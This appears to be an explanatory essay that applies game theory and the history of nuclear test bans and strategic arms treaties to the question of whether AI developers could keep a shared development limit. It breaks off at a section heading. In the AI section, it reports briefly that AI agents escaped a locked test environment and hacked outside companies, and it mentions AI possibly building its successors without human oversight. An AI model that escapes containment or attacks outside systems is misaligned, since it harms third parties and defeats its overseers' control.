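# How Shared Limits on Dangerous Technology Are Kept for Decades, and Whether AI Developers Could Keep One

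## What a shared development threshold is and why it is hard to keep

A shared development threshold is a limit that rival states, companies or laboratories agree not to cross in developing a technology. Each accepts the limit on the understanding that the others accept it too. The limit covers making, testing or fielding the technology, so it applies earlier than a ban on use. A government that promises never to fire a weapon first, for example, may still build more of them. Rival governments have agreed to limits on nuclear explosions, long-range missiles and biological weapons, and biologists have set several for their own laboratories. Some of these limits held for decades, while others lasted only until a party cheated or withdrew.

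Such a limit can take four forms. A pause, or moratorium, stops an activity for a set or open-ended time, often without a treaty. For example, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council each declared one on nuclear test explosions. A ceiling limits the number of something. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each of them 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. A forbidden capability is something the parties may not have in any quantity, such as germ weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. A trigger threshold imposes duties on a party that crosses it but does not by itself require that party to stop, as when an AI company promises stronger safeguards for any model that could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon.

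The form of a threshold determines what the parties must be able to detect. Checking a ceiling means counting, while checking a ban on a capability means being able to find a single hidden example, which is usually harder. A trigger threshold works only if somebody, often the developer, measures the capability honestly and then acts on the result. Some pauses are easier to check than others. Other states would notice a nuclear test, but they might well miss quiet preparations for one, or a state that kept producing uranium or plutonium for warheads after promising to stop. Cleobury's RSIS paper *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (2024) describes moratoria as politically but not legally binding, revocable at any time, and unlikely to come with inspections, because each state declares its own. Cleobury nonetheless thinks a moratorium gains value with age,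 since a state that breaks a long-standing norm faces greater political consequences.

### The dilemma in numbers

Suppose two rivals, A and B, have agreed on a limit, and each must decide whether to keep it or attempt a breakout. A breakout means crossing the limit, usually in secret, to gain a lead before the other can respond. Each outcome gets a score for each rival, with A's first.

| | B keeps the limit | B crosses it |
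|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A crosses it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two sides, A and B, share a limit, and score each outcome with numbers invented for illustration. Each side scores 3 if both keep the limit and 1 if both cross it and race. If only one crosses, it scores 4 and the other falls behind and scores 0. A does better by crossing whether B keeps the limit (4 instead of 3) or crosses it (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both cross and score 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the limit. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

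*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's capability weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. In this model, a state that pauses alone loses security for as long as its rival keeps advancing, even though its own systems are no worse than before.

The claim that mutual restraint beats a mutual race is more open to dispute. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two developers score 2 each in a round if both cut corners and 1 each if both take care. Within a single round there is no dilemma, since both are content to race. The dilemma appears only because the risk of losing everything builds up. Over the whole race, two careful developers expect 59 points each, while two careless ones expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster,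 so racing leaves both worse off once the chance of disaster passes about 13 percent. A government or company that thinks the danger is lower than that has no reason, in this game, to want a limit. Inspecting a rival's conduct cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how dangerous the technology is.

Rivals who face the dilemma only once have no way out of it. Rivals who face each other repeatedly can do better, since each can punish later what the other does now. How much that later punishment matters to them depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 in the next period is worth δ today. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission on firms that keep prices high without any open agreement, ties δ to the interest rate, so that a rate of 10 percent per period gives a δ of about 0.91.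 This kind of collusion resembles arms control because each firm gains from joint restraint but would gain more, for a while, by undercutting the rest.

The simplest punishment is the rule called grim trigger, under which both sides keep the limit until one of them breaches it, and then race for good. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, a set of lecture notes, works through the calculation, and with the payoffs above it runs like this. Keeping the limit brings 3 in every period, a stream worth 3/(1−δ). Crossing it brings 4 once and 1 in every period afterwards, worth 4 + δ/(1−δ). After multiplying both sides by (1−δ), keeping the limit is at least as good when

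3 ≥ 4(1−δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

In symbols, restraint can hold if δ ≥ (T−C)/(T−R). The numerator is what a cheat gains in the period of the breach, and the denominator is how much the cheat's payoff drops once the race begins. Each rival must value the next period at least a third as much as the present one, which is not demanding.

The punishment does not have to last forever. If both sides race for one period after a breach and then return to the limit, the patience required rises to 1/2. With two periods of racing, it is about 0.37. Meeting this requirement makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If two rivals each expect the other to race, both will race, however patient they are, because racing is the best response to that expectation.

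Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, had listed similar conditions that favour cooperation: a party gains little by exploiting others, loses little when others exploit it, gains a lot if both sides cooperate, loses a lot if neither does, and expects the other side to cooperate. The formula above leaves out S, the loss from being exploited, because it assumes that the rival will show restraint. S matters as soon as a party doubts that assumption. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, thinks that states are more likely in economic matters than in security to lose little from a rival's cheating but a lot if cooperation collapses.

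The calculation so far assumes that a breach is discovered after one period. If discovery takes k periods, the cheat collects 4 in each of them before the punishment starts, and the requirement becomes δ^k ≥ 1/3. The discount factor δ must then be at least about 0.76 for a delay of four periods and 0.91 for a delay of twelve. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same rule in continuous time for two states that cannot detect or answer a violation until after a fixed lag.

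These figures allow for slow discovery. If a period is a year, a government that discounts the future at 10 percent a year still meets the condition when discovery takes eleven years. Doubt about whether the relationship will last shortens the tolerable delay. Ivaldi and colleagues find that the risk, in any period, of an outside innovation wiping out both parties' positions has the same effect as a lower discount factor. With a one-in-five chance of such an upset each year, the tolerable delay falls from eleven years to three.

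Two of their other results make restraint look harder. First, it gets harder as the number of firms grows. In their basic market, the required δ is 1/2 for two firms, 2/3 for three and 4/5 for five, because each firm's share of the joint profit shrinks while the profit from undercutting everybody stays the same. This applies to AI companies to the extent that they compete for a single market. Second, restraint is harder when firms cannot tell cheating from bad luck. If they cannot see one another's prices and sales sometimes collapse by chance, they have to start a price war after every collapse, even those that nobody caused, because otherwise a firm could cheat and blame chance. If chance collapses happen in more than half of all periods, firms cannot sustain the arrangement at all.

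Rivals have to agree on a limit before they can enforce it. Fearon finds that when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, a deal is easier to enforce, but each side also has more reason to hold out for better terms because it will live with them for longer. Lopsided terms are harder to enforce, since the side with the worse share is more tempted to renege. He adds that states have little reason to negotiate seriously when they expect no enforceable deal, so the agreements on record come disproportionately from cases where enforcement was feasible. The survival rate of past arms control agreements therefore probably overstates the prospects of a new limit in a field where nobody yet knows how to check compliance.

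### When one breakout is decisive

The repeated game rests on an assumption that is easy to pass over: once the breach is known, the cheat drops to a score of 1, the same as everybody else in the race. Suppose that a breakout instead leaves a lasting advantage, and that the cheat scores V in every period of the race that follows. The requirement becomes

δ^k ≥ (T−C)/(T−V).

The right-hand side is the familiar one third when V is 1, one half when V is 2, and two thirds when V is 2.5. When V reaches 3 it equals 1, which no rival with a discount factor below 1 can satisfy, because a cheat now does as well under punishment as under the limit and also keeps the early gains. If V is 4, cheating yields 4 for ever and keeping the limit yields 3 for ever. A more patient rival then has a stronger reason to cheat, since it gives more weight to an advantage that never ends.

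Fearon recognises this gap in the theory. He writes that tit-for-tat may not secure cooperation when a move today shifts the balance of power tomorrow, because the victim may no longer be able to retaliate effectively. In business, the counterpart is a drastic innovation that drives a rival out of the market. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that the more likely such innovations are, the harder collusion is to sustain. For AI, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises the possibility that an actor who broke the rules at scale, even briefly, could do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive lead before others could respond. The paper adds that if verification ran in nearly real time, the actor would have to finish the decisive move extremely quickly, perhaps within hours.

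The prospect of being discovered while a response would still help can still deter a decisive breakout. The response window runs from the start of the breakout until a response would no longer help. Let q be the chance that the rival finds out within that window and restarts its own programme, which cuts the cheat's payoff to 1. A cheat can then expect q × 1 + (1−q) × 4, and keeping the limit is at least as good when q is 1/3 or more. This is the same fraction as in the repeated game, but it now measures the chance of timely detection, which Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, treats as something the parties must give something up to get. A one-in-three chance of detection is a thin safeguard. It is enough to deter a party that calculates correctly, but one that miscalculates, or wants to win more than the payoff table assumes, would still get away with cheating two times in three.

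### Four ways a limit ends

In a secret breach, a party crosses the limit and hides that it has done so, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention. The party benefits because others discover the breach only after a delay, k.

Open withdrawal is harder to explain from the table, because a party that announces its exit gives the other side a chance to respond, and both drop from 3 to 1. Leaving makes sense for a party that believes its rival is already cheating, since it then moves from 0 to 1. The United States gave a reason of that kind, citing alleged Russian violations, when it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 agreement with the Soviet Union that banned a class of ground-launched missiles. Cleobury recounts that it later refused a Russian proposal for a moratorium on the same missiles.

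Expiry means that the limit runs out on a date fixed in advance, as New START did in February 2026. In theory, if both sides know the end date, they will cross the limit in the last period, because nobody can punish them afterwards. Knowing this, neither has a reason to hold back in the period before. Slantchev shows that the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so both sides race from the start. The reasoning does not hold when the end is uncertain, and treaties with end dates have not generally collapsed on signature, presumably because the parties thought they might renew or replace them.

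A limit erodes when its wording stays the same but technology makes it easier to cross or bypass. A ceiling on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, could erode as training methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability each year, then after three years developers could stay under the ceiling and build models that would once have required eight times the permitted compute. Grim trigger does not remedy this, because it punishes breaches and no party has broken a rule.

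### Why the question now concerns AI

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described an industry coming to think that it may soon need to slow down, in which any company or country that slows alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. In June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had become the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. (A frontier developer is a company or state programme that trains models at or near the highest level of capability.) In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. That same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, according to *More than 1,200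 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic had also warned in June that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. That ability could change V in the game, because a lead of a few months might compound until no rival could close it. But if rivals can copy new methods within months, V stays near 1, and the slower retaliation that supports ordinary agreements could support this one too.

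## The halt in nuclear test explosions

In the fifty years after 1945, states set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, about one every nine days. In the thirty years since, they have announced fewer than a dozen. These figures come from *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026). Floyd heads the Vienna organisation that runs the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT). The treaty has never entered into force, so in practice the halt depends on national moratoria.

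Weapon designers test to learn whether a new warhead works, so a test ban limits development. A state that gives up testing can keep the weapons it has, but it will struggle to field very different ones.

### From the first moratorium to the 1996 treaty

The first halt lasted just under three years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. No treaty required the halt, and the talks stalled over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its territory. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said his country would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

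At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so the next day. It set off more than fifty explosions in about two months, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. A series on that scale takes many months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been working on it while the moratorium still held. The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a large atmospheric series. The world total for 1962 reached 178 tests, the highest on record.

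The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests without entering its territory, but it still allowed underground tests. Hall (2026) recounts in *30 years later* that protests over the health and environmental effects of testing had led to the ban, and that the nuclear powers then went on developing new weapons underground. The treaty did a great deal for public health but rather little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out about two thirds of their tests after signing it.

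In 1974 the two governments agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They then quarrelled for years over whether Soviet tests complied. American analysts estimated the yield Y, in kilotons, from the seismic magnitude m, using a rule of the form

m = a + b log₁₀ Y,

with b at roughly 0.8. The constant a depends on the rock. The old, hard rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carried seismic waves with less loss than the rock under Nevada, which made a larger by about 0.4. Anyone who applied the Nevada constant to a Soviet test overestimated its yield by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.8), or about three. A legal test of 150 kilotons then looked like one of nearly 500.

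Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes how arguments over Soviet cheating held up the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in the US Senate during the Reagan years. For more than a decade, a government that complied with the treaty could have seemed to violate it, because nobody had calibrated the measurement of explosions. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. This largely settled the dispute, and the treaty came into force in December 1990.

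Gorbachev had meanwhile tried stopping alone. He began a moratorium in August 1985, but the United States went on testing, and he gave up after eighteen months. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, and a year later he declared another moratorium. France suspended its tests in April 1992. In the United States, Congress imposed a nine-month halt that autumn against President Bush's wishes. The law allowed up to fifteen more tests before the end of September 1996, mostly for safety, but President Clinton used none of them. Britain tested in Nevada, so it had to stop as well.

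Negotiations on a complete ban began in January 1994. They became more important in 1995, when the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made that treaty permanent. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), they did so on the basis of a commitment to finish the test ban by 1996. France and China wanted to conduct more tests first. France carried out six between September 1995 and January 1996, and China conducted its last in July 1996. India blocked consensus at the negotiating conference, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September.

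The CTBT bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. Eight of them never have: the United States, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Almost all other countries support the treaty, and *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian daily Коммерсантъ, reports 179 ratifications.

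### How the network finds an explosion

The treaty provides for 337 monitoring facilities, of which 307 were certified and operating by February 2026, according to Floyd (2026). The facilities use four monitoring methods.

| Method | Planned facilities | What the instruments record |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations | Waves travelling through rock |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 stations | Sound travelling through the oceans |
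| Infrasound | 60 stations | Air-pressure waves too low to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80 stations and 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases in the air |

Eleven hydroacoustic stations can monitor all the oceans because a deep layer of seawater carries sound for thousands of kilometres. Infrasound stations monitor the atmosphere for explosions. Most of the difficulty is in monitoring underground explosions, which is done in stages.

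An underground blast compresses the surrounding rock and sends out waves that reach seismic stations on other continents within minutes. The primary stations send their readings to Vienna continuously. Software there searches for signals at several stations that could have come from a single source, and the differences in arrival time give its position and depth. Analysts can rule out a test if the source lies deeper than anyone can drill. Otherwise, they compare the compressional and shear waves. An explosion produces mainly compressional waves because it pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake produces strong shear waves because blocks of rock slide past each other.

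Proof that an explosion was nuclear has to come from radioactive material, because a large charge of ordinary explosive produces much the same seismic waves. Xenon is the most useful, because it does not react chemically with the rock and can seep out through cracks. When a station detects some, analysts use weather records to work out where the air came from. Detection takes time and some luck. Xenon from North Korea's first test, in 2006, reached a station in northern Canada after about two weeks. The network found none after the 2009 test, and xenon from the 2013 test took nearly eight weeks to turn up in Japan. The Vienna organisation passes its data to member states, which decide for themselves what happened.

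Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, says the monitoring network can detect explosions anywhere in the world down to about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield. He adds that it detected all six North Korean tests. The network can detect much smaller explosions at known test sites, because analysts can compare a new signal with those of earlier explosions. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites an estimate that such comparisons could reveal underground explosions of a few tonnes or less.

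A state can try to avoid detection by the network by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground chamber instead of packing it tightly into rock. NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads, compares this to a stealth aircraft that looks smaller on radar. In the most effective case on record, in a salt dome, the apparent yield fell by a factor of 70. Liang reports that the US National Academies of Sciences expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock, which would make a 300-tonne test register as 8 to 15 tonnes. However, the tester could not be sure of the factor in advance.

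The treaty allows short-notice inspections to investigate such small events, but only once it enters into force. This leaves a real gap, but a country that cheated would gain little from it. According to the National Academies, tests under 100 tonnes can help with safety and with simple low-yield fission devices, and tests of up to a kiloton can help improve the implosion designs that set off a nuclear weapon. Proving a new thermonuclear warhead normally takes a larger explosion. In the terms of the earlier model, a test that would bring a large advantage is almost certain to be found at once.

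### Why the tested states could afford to stop

A government that gives up testing still has to know whether its warheads will work. Plutonium and explosives age, and engineers install replacement parts that differ slightly from the originals. The United States developed stockpile stewardship to assess its warheads without a nuclear explosion.

Each year technicians take apart a sample of warheads and look for signs of ageing. Scientists also set off conventional explosives around a mock core and X-ray it as it collapses. In tunnels under Nevada, they compress real plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The nuclear powers understand the CTBT to allow these subcritical experiments. At a laboratory in California, giant lasers squeeze pellets of fusion fuel to reproduce some of the conditions inside a thermonuclear blast. Scientists combine the results in supercomputer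 models. The heads of the weapons laboratories report every year on whether the United States needs to test again, and so far they have not asked for a test.

This cost about $4.5 billion a year in the 1990s, and the money helped to reconcile the laboratories to the ban. It also depended heavily on data from past tests, because computer models of warheads have to be checked against real measurements. The United States had carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 test explosions, while China had carried out 45. The same promise not to test was therefore a bigger sacrifice for China, which had fewer results to work from.

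Substitutes for nuclear test explosions have kept improving. nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a privately developed fusion plant under construction in New Mexico. By the end of the decade, the plant is supposed to expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast, partly to check that new designs will have the desired effect. Laboratory work that began as a way to maintain old warheads may thus help produce new ones. The rule against explosions has eroded slightly, since it now prevents less than it used to. But better substitutes may also have prolonged the moratorium, since a government that can get most of what it wants in a laboratory has less reason to resume testing.

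### Why tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea did not end the halt

India tested in May 1998, less than two years after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature, and Pakistan followed within weeks. North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017. None of the three had signed the CTBT, so their tests defied the norm against testing but did not break any commitment under that treaty.

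The larger powers did not resume nuclear testing after India's explosions in 1998, although grim trigger, the rule under which one breach ends restraint for good, would have required it. India's explosions also met a condition in the 1992 act that halted US tests, which provided that the prohibition would lapse if any foreign state tested after September 1996. The United States imposed sanctions instead of testing.

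The United States and Russia probably kept to the halt because the newcomers were so far behind. An Indian or North Korean fission bomb did not make American or Russian warheads less reliable, and another explosion in Nevada would not have undone the newcomers' tests. Sanctions at least punished the state responsible. In 1961, by contrast, the tests came from the Soviet Union, a rival of equal rank whose results could alter the nuclear balance, and the United States resumed its own tests within two weeks. A limit among leaders can evidently survive breaches by outsiders, as long as the outsiders do not threaten to catch up.

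India and Pakistan both declared moratoria of their own after 1998 and have kept them. North Korea has not tested since September 2017.

### Accusations and threats since 2023

Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT in November 2023. It said it was only matching the United States, which had never ratified the treaty, and would not test unless the United States did. Russia remained a signatory, and the withdrawal did not change any physical activity, though the Arms Control Association calls the decision cynical.

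On 30 October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear. He had given the order to the Department of War, but Lewis and Stein (2025) note in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for the warheads. Some officials and commentators thought he meant missile tests. A few days later the energy secretary said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin nonetheless told his officials to draft proposals on preparing for Russian tests.

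The American case for matching other countries' nuclear tests rests on the charge that they already test in secret, but US officials have contradicted one another about this. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, as saying that the CIA believes both Russia and China have carried out small tests that exceed the American zero-yield standard. The same article reports that Vice Admiral Richard Correll, who has since taken over the US nuclear command, told senators that neither country had conducted an explosive test.

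In February 2026 the State Department directly accused China for the first time. It alleged a decoupled test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, and said China was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American testing. Its envoy in Vienna pointed out, in an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), that the monitoring network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test.

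That defence is weaker than it sounds. Six days after the interview, Floyd confirmed that the network had recorded two seismic events near Lop Nur, twelve seconds apart, at the time in question. They were far too small for anyone to determine their cause from that data alone. The Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, whose findings Liang reports, found strong compressional waves like those from an explosion, but added that earthquakes can look similar when the best data come from a single station. It could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* notes that the United States complained in 2020 that China had blocked the Vienna organisation's access to its seismic sensors. The public evidence does not establish whether China conducted a test.

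Governments could narrow this gap without waiting for the treaty. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, proposes voluntary measures at the former test sites to show that activity there complies with the ban. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials have discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China raised first. A Chinese news report, 观察者网's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), adds that the talks also touched on test sites. The talks remained informal and had produced no agreement by October. NNSA has meanwhile looked for a technical remedy, setting off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September to learn how to recognise a decoupled blast.

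The moratoria still stood at the beginning of December 2026. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council had openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1996. РИА Новости's *Россия примет меры при возобновления ядерных испытаний, заявил Ульянов* (2026) reports that Russia's envoy in Vienna said in mid-November that it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing, and that Russia would respond if the United States or anyone else tested first. Horsford's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* had proposed requiring congressional approval for any American test.

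### Had the leaders simply learned enough?

A sceptic can explain all this without giving much credit to restraint. On this view, the United States and the Soviet Union tested until they had nothing more to learn from it, then stopped and urged everyone else to stop too. This fits the order of events, since the superpowers stopped first while France and China insisted on a last round. It also fits the collapse of the moratorium that began in 1958, when thermonuclear weapons were still new. Even the warnings against renewed American tests are consistent with this view, because the experts Losey (2025) interviewed for *Experts* expected other countries to follow and use the chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge.

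But not all the leaders thought they had finished testing. Soviet and American tests continued into the 1990s, and President Bush opposed the halt that Congress forced on him. By 1992, however, the information from further tests mattered less because the Cold War was over, neither side urgently needed a new warhead, and laboratories offered a partial substitute. Some people still want more tests. Bolt (2026), in *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear*, reports that the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey wants them in order to find out how well modern technology would withstand a nuclear attack.

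China is harder for the sceptic to explain. It stopped after 45 tests and has since been expanding and modernising its arsenal, so it surely had more to learn than the United States did. Yet in thirty years nobody has shown that it carried out a test large enough for the network to identify. India has not tested since 1998, after even fewer explosions. For these states, the likely consequences of being caught, including sanctions and a return to testing by rivals with better laboratories, must have outweighed the knowledge they gave up. If the American accusation is true, this account needs qualifying but still holds, because China would have cheated only at yields where it could hope to escape detection.

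The sceptic therefore seems right about why the superpowers began the halt, but only partly right about why it spread and lasted. This matters for AI because every frontier developer still expects to learn a great deal from its next model. A limit on training would require all of them to make the kind of sacrifice China made in 1996, without a monitoring network already in place to detect large breaches.

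## American and Russian ceilings on strategic weapons, 1972 to 2026

A government that has given up nuclear testing can still build any number of warheads from a working design. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their strategic weapons, roughly those that can reach the other side's homeland, through a separate series of agreements that began in May 1972 and ended in February 2026. For about 45 of those 54 years, the two countries observed some ceiling on their missiles or warheads, although one of the treaties never legally came into force.

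### What each agreement capped

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first two agreements in Moscow on the same day. One, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles (silos on land and tubes on submarines) for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited interceptors that could shoot down incoming missiles. Its supporters argued that a shield on one side would push the other to build enough missiles to overwhelm it. They also thought a crisis would be less dangerous if neither side could hope to strike first and block the retaliation.

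| Agreement | Signed | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I | 1972 | United States: 1,054 launchers on land and up to 710 on submarines; Soviet Union: 1,618 and up to 950 |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | 200 interceptors each at two sites, cut by a 1974 protocol to 100 at one site |
| SALT II | 1979 | 2,400 launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250 |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) | 1991 | 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each |
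| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) | 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads each |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, each |

SALT I limited missile launchers, because satellites could photograph silos, but it did not limit warheads. American engineers had already fitted a Minuteman missile with three warheads that could each hit a separate target, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years. Both sides added thousands of warheads without exceeding the launcher limit.

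SALT II set the same total of launchers and bombers for both sides, with a lower ceiling on missiles with several warheads. President Carter signed it in June 1979, but after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, he asked the Senate to delay its vote, which never took place. Both governments kept to the main limits anyway, each on condition that the other did. President Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, continued this policy for almost six years. In November 1986, eleven months after the treaty would have expired, his government put into service one more bomber with cruise missiles than the limits allowed. Even before that, observance had been partial, since the Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and bombers in 1979 and never made the required cut to 2,250.

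START I was the first of these treaties to require deep cuts. The text in the State Department's *START Treaty* allows each side to put only 1,540 of its 6,000 warheads on heavy land-based missiles, the Soviet weapons that American planners most feared in a first strike. SORT was far looser. It had no inspections of its own, and its ceiling took effect only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire.

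### How the two sides checked New START

A missile's nose cone hides its warheads, so START I attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, whether or not it carried that many. New START counted the actual re-entry vehicles, the cones that each carry one warhead back through the atmosphere. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons aboard its bombers. Inspectors would have found nothing to count, so the treaty arbitrarily counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20. Fifty bombers counted as 50 warheads towards the limit of 1,550 but could have carried 800 to 1,000. Warheads in storage did not count.

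Checking began with a database that each side gave the other twice a year, listing its missiles, launchers and bombers with their types and locations. Every missile and bomber had its own identifier. Between these exchanges, the two governments notified each other of changes. Russia, for example, had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, which helped American satellites to follow it. Article X of the treaty, reproduced in the State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), forbade each side to jam the other's satellites or hide weapons from them, but allowed ordinary shelters and cover at missile bases.

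Only on-site inspectors could count warheads. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites that held only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile. The hosts could cover its re-entry vehicles to hide their design, but the inspectors had to be able to count them, and they compared the count with the number declared for that missile.

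Ten random checks a year can make cheating risky even when a country has several hundred missiles. Suppose a government secretly put one extra warhead on 50 of its 500 missiles. Each check would have a one in ten chance of finding an overloaded missile. All ten would miss with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the government would have a 65 percent chance of being caught within a year. If it put five extra warheads on each of ten missiles instead, the yearly chance would fall to 18 percent, but the chance over five years would be about 64 percent. Either scheme would increase its deployed warheads by only 3 percent.

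By February 2018 the two countries had carried out 252 inspections and exchanged more than 14,700 notifications, according to the Arms Control Association. That is 36 inspections a year for seven years, so each side had used its full allowance. Both had also met the ceilings on time, Russia with 1,444 deployed warheads and the United States with 1,350. Russia complained that it could not confirm how the Americans had converted some submarine tubes and bombers to remove them from the count, but inspections continued. The two countries had carried out 328 by the time the pandemic stopped them in March 2020.

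### Renewal, withdrawal and expiry

The two sides sometimes kept to ceilings after the agreements that set them had expired. When SALT I expired in October 1977, each side had announced that it would keep to the limits while talks on SALT II continued. START I expired in December 2009, fourteen months before New START took effect. Inspections lapsed in between, but neither side used the gap to build up its forces. New START came within two days of expiring in 2021. The first Trump administration had resisted an extension because it wanted China in the negotiations. President Biden then agreed with Russia on the single five-year extension that the treaty permitted.

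The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, six months after giving notice. President Bush said the treaty prevented his government from developing defences against missile attacks by terrorists or hostile smaller states. The Soviet Union had warned in 1991 that a US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty would justify leaving START I. Russia nevertheless stayed in START I and signed SORT three weeks before the withdrawal took effect. But it abandoned START II, which was not yet in force and would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

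Verification under New START broke down in stages. The United States tried to restart inspections in 2022, but Russia refused, according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation in Washington. That August Russia formally barred American inspectors, complaining that its own inspectors lacked equal access to US sites. In January 2023 the State Department reported that Russia was not complying, the first such accusation in the treaty's history (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). A month later President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded by withholding its own information and revoking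 Russian inspectors' visas. Both countries said they would stay under the numerical limits.

For New START's last three years, each side therefore checked the other's compliance mainly by satellite. Satellites could still show silos and submarines, but nobody was counting re-entry vehicles. The State Department thought that Russia had probably been under the limit of 1,550 warheads at the end of 2022. It was less sure in its report on 2024, which FAS's *The Aftermath* quotes. It said that Russia had been close to the limit for much of the year and might have gone slightly over it at times.

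In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the numerical limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* reports doubts that Russia made the offer in good faith, since it included no verification. Other experts wanted to restart inspections before the treaty ended, so that an informal extension would begin from a known baseline. The two sides neither restarted inspections nor agreed to an extension, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its ban on interfering with satellites lapsed too, which removed a legal protection for the only means of verification the two sides still had.

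### What the two sides have said and done since

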